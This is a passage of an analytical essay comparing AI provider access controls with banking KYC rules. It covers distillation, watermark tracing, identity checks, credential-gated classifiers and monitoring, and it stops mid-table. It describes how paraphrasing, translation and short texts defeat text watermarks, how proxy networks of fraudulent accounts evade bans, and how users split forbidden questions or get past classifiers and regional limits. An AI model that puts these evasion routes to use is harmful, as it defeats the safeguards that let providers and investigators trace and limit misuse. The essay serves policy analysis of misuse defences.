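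The calm after GLM-5.3's release is weak evidence about the danger in April, because defenders had spent more than four months on repairs by then. It could mean that the danger was exaggerated or that the delay worked. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know how many of the flaws that GLM-5.3 can exploit were open in April and fixed by August.

In biology, where there is no quick fix, a delay helps mainly if governments and companies use the time to make the physical steps harder, for example by screening DNA orders.

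### Whether the leaders stay ahead

The case for gating is stronger if the most capable closed models keep their lead, and so far they have. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 171 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, 11 points above the open-weight GLM-5.3. Open-weight models haven't been closing the overall gap either. Epoch AI estimated the average gap at around three months in October 2025 and four months for January to May 2026.

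If open-weight models always trail by six months, the leading companies will always have something that nobody else offers, but each ability will become available without a check six months after it appears. A provider would repeatedly face the situation in the second row of the table, with a new ability each time. It would have to decide which abilities to gate, and it could reasonably remove the check from older ones once a substitute was available.

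A gap in one ability will last only if developers of open-weight models can't reproduce that ability or are unwilling to publish it. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed companies may dominate in some areas by training directly on feedback from their users, and treats the long-run gap as a question of economics more than ability. Companies that give away expensive models may eventually stop if the models earn too little. Governments could also forbid them to publish. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the US government debated a ban over the summer and decided against it. An American ban would not have bound the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot. FATF's lists exist to solve the same problem in finance.

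### How much distillation narrows the gap

Developers might also use a gated model to build substitutes for it. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains another model on them. In September 2026, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of doing this to American models on an industrial scale.

A US official said that Washington considers such distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have something to gain, since the American explanation supports tighter restrictions and the Chinese one gives local engineers more credit.

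Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which show that distillation has spread from academic experiments to industry. In a project published in November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to train an Alibaba model. That model was already capable, which suggests a limit on what distillation can do, and Reuters notes that it can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing. But the documents don't show how much of the gap distillation has closed. Measuring that would require comparing the same model trained with and without answers from American models.

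The dispute affects how much due diligence could achieve. If distillation is the main reason the gap is closing, a provider that keeps distillers out will delay substitutes, and its refusals of other dangerous customers will matter for longer. If distillation is one of several reasons, the gap will still close, but somewhat later.

Distillers are hard to keep out. At the current price of Claude Mythos 5.2, the output for 5,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $400, which would hardly stand out on a small company's bill. Collecting millions of answers costs much more, but a distiller can spread the requests over many accounts, so the provider has to work out which accounts belong to the same customer.

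## Tying an output to an account and a person

A provider that has grouped thousands of accounts under one customer still has to identify that customer. The fifth premise is that the provider can do this, and that an investigator who has only a harmful output can trace it to the person responsible.

Suppose a company's staff receive the password thief's email about an upgrade, and the police suspect that a model wrote it. Before they can hold anyone responsible, they have to establish four links:

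1. From output to model: which model, if any, wrote the email?
2. From model to account: which of the model's customers asked for it?
3. From account to person: who was using the account?
4. From person to purpose: what did that person want the email for?

When a contractor pays a deputy minister's company by bank transfer, investigators can use the record to trace both accounts and the people behind them, so they have to infer only the payment's purpose. An email written by an AI model shows a sender's address, which may be false, but doesn't identify the model or the account used to generate the text.

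### How a text watermark works

Providers can watermark text so that it can be traced to their models. EU law has required providers to mark AI-generated text since August 2, 2026, and the transition period for older systems ended on December 2, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

A language model writes one token at a time, and at many steps several tokens would do. The email can promise an upgrade "soon" or "shortly", and normally a random number decides. Watermarking replaces that number with one that the holder of a secret key can check later. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe Google DeepMind's method, SynthID-Text. A simplified version with a single round works like this:

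1. The software combines the key with the last four tokens and uses the result to give every possible next token a score of 0 or 1. The scores look random, but the same key and the same four tokens always produce the same scores.
2. The model draws two candidates for the next token, using its ordinary probabilities.
3. The software keeps the candidate with the higher score, or picks at random if they tie.
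4. To test a text later, someone with the key recalculates the scores of its tokens and takes the average.

In text from any other source, about half the tokens score 1, and in watermarked text more of them do. If the two candidates are different tokens, the winner scores 0 only when both do, so it scores 1 three times out of four. If one token is so probable that the model draws it twice, the software has no choice to make, and the chance of a 1 stays at 50%.

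Suppose the candidates differ at 40% of the steps. On average, 60% of the tokens will then score 1, compared with 50% in ordinary text. A 20-token sentence would average 12 such tokens instead of 10, and ordinary text would reach 12 about a quarter of the time. A 1,000-token report would average 600 instead of 500, and ordinary text would almost never reach 600. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, arranged like a knockout tournament, which gets more evidence from each token. But their method also needs enough text and enough steps where the model could plausibly choose different tokens.

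Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), it can show only how likely it is that Claude was involved in a text. It can't distinguish a text Claude wrote from one Claude heavily edited. It also can't show whether another company's model wrote the text, because that company would have a different key.

The watermark now covers Anthropic's current models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, even when customers use them through another company's cloud. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the police, regulators, journalists and researchers among those who can apply to use the detector, which is still in private preview. Police who don't know which company's model produced an output have to try one detector after another. That should become easier by February 2, 2027, the deadline the EU's voluntary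 code of practice sets for making detectors work together. Anthropic has signed the code.

The watermark is weaker in computer code because a different token would often break the program. Comments leave some room for it, but a criminal can delete them. Working attack code is therefore among the hardest outputs to trace, although investigators would particularly like to trace it.

### What rewriting does to a watermark

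Each token's score depends on the four tokens before it, so changing one token can spoil five scores. *Watermark under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of such changes on ten watermarking methods, with the detectors set to flag 1% of unmarked texts by mistake. The table gives the results for SynthID-Text on academic summaries written by a mid-sized open-weight model.

| Change to the text | Watermarked texts detected |
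| --- | --- |
| None | 99.8% |
| Synonyms for some words | 91.9% |
| Paraphrase of 20% of the text | 65.4% |
| Paraphrase of 40% of the text | 49.8% |
| Typing errors | 32.1% |
| Translation into French and back | 23.2% |
| Marked passage placed in a human text ten times as long | 3.9% |

Some methods survived better. With one that favours the same words throughout, regardless of the preceding text, the detector still caught 92.1% of texts after translation. But stronger models are better at rewriting. In a test described in *VOW* (2026), no method remained reliably detectable after GPT-5.6 Luna paraphrased the watermarked texts. Having Luna rewrite an email costs almost nothing.

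Watermarks are hard to detect in short texts, even unedited ones. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, tested three methods on watermarked texts of 50 tokens, and the detectors missed between 70% and 83% of them. The detector for an open-source version of SynthID-Text also flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts as AI-generated, including a standard sentence from a typing test.

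These results provide little evidence about long documents or Google's own version, which Tamim and Khan did not test. They are more relevant to a phishing email, which may be only 100 tokens long. The EU code doesn't require a watermark on free-form text under 200 tokens, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026).

A positive watermark result can also mislead. Tamim and Khan cite research showing that attackers can forge watermarks and that a model trained on another model's answers can inherit traces of the other model's watermark. A detector might therefore attribute a text to Claude when a model distilled from Claude wrote it.

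### From the model to the account

If the thief's email is long enough, nobody has edited it, and Anthropic's detector gives a strong result, the police will know which company to ask. But Claude's watermark contains nothing about the user, the organisation or the conversation. Similarly, a banknote's watermark helps to show that a central bank issued the note, but not who withdrew it.

Anthropic could search its logs for the email's wording. Dathathri and colleagues describe this method but note that it requires the provider to store everyone's conversations. Logs usually last 30 days, so the police would have to find the email quickly. The search would also fail if the thief had changed the wording much.

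Another option is a watermark that contains an account number. *HiMark* (2026) is one of several proposals for these multi-bit watermarks, which commonly use different tokens to carry different binary digits. Thirty digits can number a billion accounts. In a 300-token email, the detector would then have about ten tokens for each digit, and one misread digit could point to somebody else's account. Error-correcting codes can catch such mistakes, but they add digits and so leave fewer tokens for each.

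An account number in every text would also be intrusive, since it could identify an employee who used a model to polish an anonymous complaint about their employer. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* (2025) presents the technique as an aid to investigating misuse. It recommends encrypting or otherwise protecting the identifiers, and never relying on the watermark alone in serious cases. The EU code makes logging optional and encourages providers to leave privacy-sensitive information out of the metadata they attach to files, as the news standards body IPTC notes.

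A legislature could decide that tracing criminals matters more than these objections and require both account numbers and longer retention. That would catch careless users, but others could still rewrite the text with a privately run open-weight model.

A bank transfer can't work without account details, because the bank needs to know whose balance to reduce and where to send the payment. A launderer who removed them would stop the payment from arriving. A phishing email written with an AI model works equally well without any trace of its origin, and its recipients have no reason to reject it for lacking one. Better technology can make the trace harder to remove, but the email will still work if someone removes it.

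An investigation that starts from an account is much easier than one that starts from an output. When Anthropic detected the 2025 espionage campaign on its own service, it could identify the organisations under attack and warn them. Investigators can use a bank's records to trace a payment from either the sender or the recipient, but an AI provider's records are useful mainly to someone who already suspects a particular account.

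### Thousands of accounts, three companies

Even when an output is traced to the correct account, the account holder may not be the person who requested it. Colleagues may share a login, and a thief with a stolen password looks like the customer who passed the identity check. The hardware security keys that OpenAI requires for its cybersecurity tiers make theft harder, but they don't stop a customer from letting someone else use the account.

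Selling access is also a business. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and improve their own models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek.

Anthropic didn't offer Claude commercially in China, so the companies got access through proxy services that resell it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it. The total averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, fewer than the 900 or so prompts that each novice sent in the biology trial. Some accounts must have been much busier than others, but a typical one might not have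 looked suspicious.

Anthropic still attributed each campaign to a specific company with high confidence. It compared IP addresses and request metadata, and some industry partners had seen the same activity on their own platforms. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

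The checks at sign-up had failed thousands of times, and Anthropic identified the companies mostly by how the accounts behaved together. That worked because the campaigns were huge and repetitive. If the password thief had sent three requests through the same proxy, Anthropic would have had almost nothing to compare. Outsiders can't check the attribution because the announcement doesn't include the underlying data. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused and used the case to argue for export controls.

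Anthropic also said that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up organisations. It has since tightened verification for all three. A programme that offers security researchers wider access gives other people a reason to pose as them.

### Applications and agents

Even without fraud, an account may not identify the person using the model. Suppose a software company builds a customer service assistant on a provider's model, and a million people use it. The provider's customer is the software company, and its account details may be accurate. If one of the million users gets something dangerous out of the assistant, the provider's log shows the software company's account. The provider can ask developers to attach a code for each user, but it may be that only the developer can match the code to a user, and the developer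 may have only an email address.

Banks have a similar problem with other banks' customers, so FATF wants banks to send customers' details with a payment. No comparable international rule requires an application to pass its users' names to the company that runs the model.

Agents further weaken the link between an output and a person. A user might tell an agent to track competitors' prices, and within days it may have sent the model hundreds of requests that nobody typed or read. It might also follow instructions that a stranger hid on a web page. The account shows whose agent it was but not who, if anyone, decided to make a particular request. A standing order at a bank also runs unattended, but the customer chose the recipient in advance.

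### An order that names couldn't satisfy

After the Amazon researchers' bypass of Claude Fable 5, the US Department of Commerce used export controls on June 12, 2026 to order Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. The order applied inside and outside the United States, even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on June 30, and general access returned the next day.

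Users' names alone would not have solved the problem. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that, under the export rules, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States. A French engineer living in Boston as a permanent resident could therefore have kept using the models, but a colleague visiting from Paris could not.

Anthropic had begun asking a small subset of users for identity documents in April. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* points out that driving licences in most US states don't show citizenship and that foreigners on visas can get them. Even if every user had uploaded a licence, Anthropic could not have sorted its users as the order required.

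Anthropic would also have needed to know who was using its business customers' accounts. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that compliance could extend to internal tools, autonomous agents and any other system that sends requests to the models. A company in Ohio might have a single account and employees of 20 nationalities, and its software might switch to the newest Claude model automatically.

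The shutdown shows that an identity check helps only with questions the provider thought to ask in advance. It is weaker evidence about banks' daily sanctions screening, because banks search for listed names, whereas the June order barred everyone without a particular legal status. A bank that had to stop serving all foreign nationals on a Friday evening might well have shut down too, although it would at least have had identity records to work from.

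A smaller group regained access sooner, when the government approved restoring Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on June 26. Before the order, Anthropic had offered that model only to a few trusted partners, so there were far fewer customers to consider than for Fable 5.

The order also raised the question of whether Anthropic had transferred anything at all, which no one has to ask about the money in a bank transfer. US rules can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. The *Harvard Law Review* essay argues that calling Claude's answers a release is a considerable stretch, because the person who gets them never sees the model's parameters or code. It expects the government to reply that users can extract a model's abilities by distillation. Someone filed a lawsuit over the order on June 23.

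### False names in finance

Defenders of the financial model can reply that bank accounts have false names too. Criminals open accounts with forged or stolen documents. They pay students, or people in debt, to lend out their accounts as "money mules". They also set up shell companies, which do no real business, and hire someone to act as director. FATF has rules on beneficial owners for this reason.

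Banks and AI companies differ only in degree in how they tie an account to a person. Banks have to verify their customers' identities, while most AI users never show a document. An AI company could check identities too, and Anthropic already asks individuals who apply for Mythos for identity documents. Extending that to everyone would mean collecting documents from hundreds of millions of people, most of whom want help with everyday tasks such as essays and spreadsheets.

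A borrowed AI account is also safer for a criminal than a borrowed bank account. A money mule can run off with the money, and police can question the mule and use bank records to trace the payment. The lender of an AI login can't take back the answers, and no ledger shows where they went. If the lender doesn't know the borrower's real name, the investigation may go no further.

However, an AI provider has a better chance than a bank of noticing that an account has been lent to someone else, because it can see what the account is used for, while a bank sees only a change in payments. If an account has been used for French history essays for a year and is suddenly used to test exploits at three in the morning, the user may still be the owner, but the provider has good reason to ask for the identity document again.

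### From the person to the purpose

Once investigators know who used an account, they still need to know why. An AI company that keeps conversations can learn this more easily than a bank can, because customers often give their reasons while using the model.

The stated reason may be a lie, as it was in the espionage campaign. Both kinds of institution therefore need outside evidence, such as a contract or written permission from the owner of the network under test, so this too is a difference of degree.

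The person who causes the harm may not be the one who asked the model for help. Suppose a security engineer uses a model to write code that demonstrates a software flaw, and publishes it after the software's maker has released a fix. A criminal copies the code and attacks companies that haven't installed the fix. The engineer used a real name, had permission and told the truth about the purpose. Even if the police traced the code perfectly through the model and the account to a person, they would identify the engineer, not the criminal.

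## Which checks before access still work

Checks before access affect only people who apply to an AI provider, so they could not have stopped the criminal, who copied the engineer's published code without ever applying. They have to distinguish the engineer from an applicant who means harm. Banks verify identity, screen names against sanctions lists, ask what the account is for, grade each customer's risk and examine the riskiest few more closely. The differences between money and AI capability weaken some of these checks far more than others.

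### Verifying identity

A bank's identity check ties later payments to someone the police can find and deters people who don't want to be found, though it rarely exposes a criminal when the account opens. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) expects identity checks on AI users to have the same two effects. They would use existing services, such as Stripe's identity verification or ORCID, a worldwide register of researchers. Wybitul puts the one-time cost at under $2 per user, although the Stripe price cited in support starts at $2. Checking 300 million people at $2 each would cost $600 million, which a leading AI company could probably afford.

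The harm to privacy is more serious. An AI provider could attach a customer's name to questions about an illness, a marriage or a plan to leave a job, while a bank can attach it to payments. Wybitul acknowledges the risk of surveillance and leaks, and recommends clear privacy policies and auditing tools, such as Clio, that hide individuals' identities. The 2026 paper *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* notes that critics judged KYC for cloud companies incompatible with privacy regulation. A provider could reduce the exposure by having an outside firm inspect the document and pass on only a confirmation.

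A customer's name is also less useful to an AI provider than to a bank, because the provider may have deleted the conversations and someone else may have used the account. People who don't want to show a passport can use an open-weight model for ordinary questions.

FATF's ban on anonymous accounts therefore fails as a rule for all AI users, because it would expose a great many people while preventing very little. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) accepts anonymous use in the lowest of its three tiers, which consists of deliberately limited models for learning. Identity checks still work, but only as a condition for access to the few capabilities that have no easy substitute. Even there, they need secure logins and logs kept long enough for an investigator to use.

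### Screening names against sanctions lists

An AI company can check applicants against government lists the same way a bank does. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose a KYC scheme for biological design tools, AI systems that predict or design proteins and other biological molecules. They would refuse access to anyone on the US government's lists of sanctioned people, terrorist organisations and restricted companies, and to anyone convicted under biological weapons laws. They favour these lists because a name is either on them or not, so nobody has to judge whether an applicant seems trustworthy.

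AI providers can still check customers against sanctions lists, but the check catches even fewer people than it does in finance. A sanctioned businessman needs a bank account that he controls, because a friend who holds his money may keep it, but he can get answers from a model with just a friend's login. The lists can also exclude harmless people. The US list of restricted entities includes some universities, and a provider that refused everyone at a listed university would exclude its botanists as well as its weapons engineers.

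### Asking the purpose

A bank asks what an account is for mainly so that it can compare later payments with the answer. When someone first applies, there is no activity to compare, so the answer needs outside evidence. Cybersecurity often has such evidence, because every network has an owner, and a security tester can show the owner's written permission, which the provider can confirm by phone. A virus has no owner to give permission. The closest equivalent is approval from a laboratory's biosafety committee, but the committee knows only what the researchers told it.

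Even an honest answer about the purpose of research can be misleading. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive research, because their superiors hadn't told them the overall aim.

The same report describes five cases in which scientists or their suppliers got around Anthropic's regional restrictions to use Claude for research with possible weapons applications. One researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on how avian influenza adapts to mammals, which could help health authorities recognise a dangerous natural strain early or help someone engineer a dangerous one. Another researcher co-wrote progress reports for a national programme and told Claude to keep the descriptions of a toxin and some viral proteins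 vague. Anyone relying on them would have learned little about the most sensitive part of the project.

Anthropic doesn't assert that any of these scientists intended harm, and most of them could probably have truthfully given a respectable purpose on a form. Providers should therefore still ask about purpose, but they should ask for evidence that someone else can confirm, such as a contract or an approved research plan. They should not unlock a dangerous ability because of a good explanation alone.

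### Grading risk by ability

Banks grade a customer's risk by such things as country, type of business and the size of transactions. For AI, grading by amount fails, and grading by profession can even point the wrong way, as with the trained virologist. A provider can still grade the abilities that customers ask for, and Wybitul has worked out one way to do it:

1. With the help of experts, the provider divides a sensitive field into content categories and chooses a credential for each.
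2. While the model is answering, a classifier checks whether the output belongs to one of the categories.
3. If it does, the system looks up whether the user holds the matching credential.
4. If the user doesn't, the system refuses and names the credential required. When the classifier is unsure, the system can instead log the exchange and review the answer before releasing it.

In Wybitul's example from pathogen biology, anyone can get basic knowledge. Protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing method, require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. Experts would set these categories by breaking a dangerous activity into parts and rating each part by how often people use it for harmless and for harmful ends. For work with a dangerous pathogen, the parts include obtaining, growing and purifying it, and running special equipment. The Chemical Weapons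 Convention is a precedent, because it controls some ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons themselves.

This design addresses the common trick of splitting a forbidden question into several that look innocent. A system that refuses all sensitive questions by default makes the attacker produce a credential for the parts too. This works only if the parts are unusual. No provider could demand a credential for the password thief's three ordinary requests. Wybitul concedes that some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of parts that harmless work needs.

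Wybitul also distinguishes between two uses of the scheme. A provider could demand credentials only for answers that it now refuses to everyone. Legitimate users can only gain from this, because they can get verified or accept the refusal as before. Wybitul adds that safety need not suffer if the verification is strict enough. Verification that strict is hard to achieve for the most dangerous answers, where a single mistaken approval could matter. A provider could also demand credentials for answers that are now freely available, which is safer but burdens legitimate users.

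To estimate that burden, Wybitul imagined a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens, and calculated that it would affect 0.85% of queries. The figure comes from the Anthropic Economic Index, which sorts a million anonymised conversations on the free and Pro versions of Claude into topics and gives each topic's share of the total. Wybitul added up the shares of the narrowest topics whose labels contained word fragments such as "virus", "bacteria", "genom", "immune" and "neuro", excluding those that also contained others such as "nutri" and "agric". A similar search for biology of any kind gave 2.98%.

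The estimate could be too high or too low. Including "neuro" adds brain science unrelated to pathogens. The count would also miss a question about a virus in a conversation labelled as homework help. The data leave out business customers, such as drug companies, who may ask about pathogens much more often.

For comparison, Wybitul notes that one existing set of safety classifiers wrongly refuses about 0.5% of queries. But checks in 0.85% of conversations, about one in 118, would not be spread evenly across users. Most people would never face one, while a biology student might face one every day, and a patient with hepatitis would have to show identification to ask about the illness. A real system would have to be much more selective than the one whose cost Wybitul estimated.

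Anthropic's experience suggests that classifiers can become more selective. The company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a new classifier cut the number of biology questions diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Users could now ask about lab results and symptoms, but virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so the model still wasn't usable for professional biology. A classifier can learn to distinguish questions about blood tests from questions about virology, but it can't determine whether the virologist asking is dangerous. Researchers developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and their questions might have looked much like those of someone planning to poison people.

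The restrictions were useful even when Anthropic didn't know who the user was. They limited the avian influenza researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. But another user, who had access through a reseller, used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The application was for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, and the classifiers didn't block it because it focused on weakening the virus.

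A provider could also build the categories into the model instead of using a separate classifier. Wybitul suggested putting the knowledge of each sensitive field in a separate module, which the model would activate when it needed that knowledge to answer. An outside mechanism would detect this, check whether the user was authorised and stop the model if not. An attacker who kept the module off to avoid the check would also lose its knowledge. Wybitul had not tested the idea, but *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) tests a similar one, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, its method closely matched the results of removing the sensitive data from training, and the separation improved with model size. The method still needs testing at the scale where it would matter, since the open-weight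 GLM-5.3 is 64 times as large as the biggest of these models.

Toh and Jain grade whole systems rather than individual answers, based on a system's capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its declared use and safety record. The highest rating decides the tier, so a developer can't put a powerful model in the open tier by offering it for education. This rule is simpler to enforce than Wybitul's, but people would need approval to use the strongest models even for essays. Wybitul's rule, like Anthropic's division between Fable and Mythos, lets everyone use a strong model for most things, and it is probably better if the classifiers are reliable.

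Risk grading carries over most directly to physical goods. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes a file on each large buyer of restricted chips, similar to the one a bank keeps on a customer. It records the buyer's identity and owners, the intended use, the results of list screening and any warning signs, and ends with a risk grade such as low, medium or high. It also records where the chips will be, so an auditor can visit the data centre to check on them, which is not possible with an AI model's answers.

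### Letting institutions vouch for users

Enhanced checks on a small group of applicants carry over to AI almost unchanged. They take a lot of staff time in a bank or an AI company, but this is manageable if few people apply. They may be more valuable for AI, because a provider can't take back an answer, so the application is its best chance to prevent harm. The main difference in the evidence is that a bank asks a customer such as a deputy minister where their money came from, whereas an AI provider needs to know where an applicant works and who supervises the work.

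Feldman and colleagues would give much of this job to universities, hospitals, companies and other research institutions. A researcher would apply through an employer, which would confirm the researcher's identity and role and vouch for the proposed use. The company that hosts the tool would keep a list of institutions it trusts. It might consider whether an institution has a biosafety committee, receives federally funded research grants and has followed the rules in the past. Access to a small protein model would require less trust than access to one that can design a whole genome. The host would also monitor use after granting access.

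Feldman and colleagues prefer checking people because checks on biological content are unreliable. Users can get around keyword filters. Software that compares a new sequence with known pathogens will miss a design that resembles none of them, and databases of what genes and proteins do are incomplete. Nobody can yet reliably predict from a sequence alone whether it will cause disease. A host can't make that prediction for each design, but an employer can at least say whether the person requesting access is a known researcher with a reason to need it.

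They also expect the burden to be small. A design usually has no practical effect until someone tests it in a laboratory, and most people with access to a laboratory already belong to an institution that has vetted them. OpenAI has a scheme of this kind, although it also subsidises research. *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*, published in October 2026, invites eligible academic laboratories to apply for sponsored access to the company's life sciences model.

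This argument challenges Wybitul less than it may appear to, because Wybitul's classifier only has to recognise that a question is about viral surface proteins, not predict what a new protein will do. Recognising the topic is feasible when the question is in English, so content categories suit a chat assistant. Vouching suits a design tool, because its output is a string of letters that even experts can't interpret. A provider of restricted virology help could use the category to decide when to ask for a credential, and the institution's word to decide whether to accept it.

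Vouching depends on how seriously the institution takes it. The US programme for dangerous pathogens and toxins, which Feldman and colleagues cite as a precedent, gives laboratories much of the responsibility for deciding who gets access. But the federal government also carries out security assessments of individuals, which a voluntary scheme would lack. In finance, FATF allows a bank to rely on another regulated firm's identification of a customer, but the bank remains responsible for mistakes. No regulator inspects how a university vouches for AI users. Under the proposal, a university that repeatedly vouched for the wrong people could lose access for all its researchers. This gives it a reason to check people carefully at first, but also to avoid reporting mistakes it discovers later.

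A biosafety committee's approval is also an imperfect signal, because the committee mainly reviews whether an experiment is safe to carry out, and a dangerous person can submit a safe experiment. *Request for Comment* (2026), from NIH, the main US funder of biomedical research, proposes to strengthen these committees. If the policy takes effect, their approval may mean more, but it would still mostly reflect the safety of the experiment rather than the trustworthiness of the person running it.

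Institutions can have bad aims too. The avian influenza researcher worked in what Anthropic called a credible institutional context, and in another of its cases, the research was planned for a military institute. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that a well-resourced state could set up a front institution, and suggest that hosts learn from how banks uncover hidden owners. That would help expose a fake laboratory, but it wouldn't help if the laboratory is real and its government wants a weapon.

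### Three applicants

Suppose three people apply for access to a model's restricted virology help, and each says they want to study how mutations affect an existing vaccine. The first develops vaccines at a university and has an approved project and a biosafety certificate. The second left a university two years ago and now analyses published virus genomes at home. The third has stolen the first applicant's university password and a scan of their certificate.

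| Check | Vaccine researcher | Independent researcher | Impostor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photo identity document and live selfie | Passes | Passes | Fails, unless the document is a good forgery |
| Sanctions lists | Passes | Passes | Passes under the stolen name |
| Stated purpose | Passes | Passes, but has nobody to confirm it | Passes by copying the researcher's project |
| Biosafety certificate | Passes | Fails | Passes if the provider accepts a scan |
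| Vouching by an institution | Passes | Fails without a sponsor | Fails if the university contacts the researcher directly |

The certificate is the weakest check here because it excludes a harmless person and may admit a dangerous one. The provider can fix the second problem by asking the issuer to confirm the certificate through a known contact. Vouching works with the same precaution. An impostor with the researcher's password will pass if the university accepts anyone who logs in correctly, but a call to the researcher's office will probably expose the theft.

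Neither precaution helps the independent researcher. Feldman and colleagues would let an institution sponsor an outsider, taking responsibility for both the person and the project. But a university has little to gain from sponsoring a stranger and would put its own researchers' access at risk. A refusal may show only that the university's lawyers are cautious, or that the applicant doesn't know anyone there, yet Feldman and colleagues treat it as a further signal of risk.

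Wybitul's finer categories offer a better answer, because a provider could refuse only the capabilities an applicant can't use safely instead of refusing the applicant altogether. Someone who analyses published genomes at home, for example, doesn't need instructions for growing a virus. A provider could check this person's identity and publications, then grant access to genome analysis but not to laboratory methods. It would still have to assess the publications by hand, and the analysis could itself be sensitive.

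A vaccine researcher who intends harm can pass every check before access. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at a US Army laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins died before a trial could test the evidence. If the FBI was right, the attacker had the job, training and institutional affiliation that these checks verify. Feldman and colleagues say that no system of access control fully solves this problem. Entry checks can make it harder for an outsider to pose as a trusted scientist, but they can't ensure that a trusted scientist won't cause harm.

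### Refusing whole groups

Banks can save money by refusing all customers like the independent researcher instead of checking each one. Charities, small foreign banks and companies that send migrants' wages to countries such as Somalia have lost their accounts through this practice, called de-risking. Most of these customers were honest, but each brought the bank little profit, a proper check was expensive, and a mistake could lead to a large fine.

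AI companies have similar incentives. An independent researcher might spend $200 a year on a model, while an hour of expert review could cost as much, and one disaster could ruin the company. In an invented example, 10,000 people apply for restricted virology help, and 500 of them have no institution. Three of the 10,000 are dangerous, including one of the 500. Refusing all 500 stops that one and turns away 499 harmless people, but the other two dangerous applicants still have employers to vouch for them. A company could therefore look strict without dealing with most of the danger.

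Foreign researchers may fare no better, because the signs of trust that Feldman and colleagues list, such as federally funded research, come largely from the American system. Wybitul notes that some certificates don't exist in every country, and recommends working with regional authorities and reviewing applications by hand in the meantime. Refusing all applicants from a country is simpler, but it excludes mostly ordinary science. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity that it linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them civilian work of no special concern.

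Feldman and colleagues defend the friction by pointing out that banks check every customer and payment systems still handle enormous volumes. This shows that a system can work with such checks, but not how the checks affect people who never got an account, because their payments aren't in the total.

A refused scientist usually loses less than a refused bank customer. A family that can't receive money from abroad may be unable to pay the rent, whereas the scientist can use a weaker model, search the literature or ask a colleague. Both the scientist's loss and the protection a refusal provides grow with the gap between the restricted model and its best substitute. When that gap is large, the company is withholding something that could speed up a vaccine, so it should spend more on distinguishing legitimate applicants from dangerous ones.

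Under FATF's 2025 amendments, countries should encourage banks to use simpler checks for low-risk customers. AI companies have no equivalent rule encouraging them to admit harmless applicants. Feldman and colleagues leave deadlines and appeals to each host, but a company has little reason to offer either if it is blamed for every bad approval and never for a wrongful refusal. If companies published the number of refusals and the reasons for them, outsiders could at least see whom the checks exclude.

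## Which checks during access still work

Once a vaccine researcher has passed every entry check, an AI company can discover harmful intent only from how the researcher uses the model. Banks have the same problem with every customer they accept, so they monitor accounts, keep records, report suspicions to the state, close accounts and sometimes warn one another. If an AI company copies these duties, almost everyone it monitors will be doing nothing wrong.

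### Monitoring when misuse is rare

This example assumes a provider with 1.2 billion users, one in a million of whom wants to use the model for serious harm. The provider's detector catches 99% of these misusers and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. The example also assumes that 100,000 people apply for a restricted tier, that 100 of them are misusers, and that the provider admits them all and monitors them with the same detector. All of these rates are assumptions, since nobody knows how common serious misuse is.

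| | All users | Restricted tier |
| --- | --- | --- |
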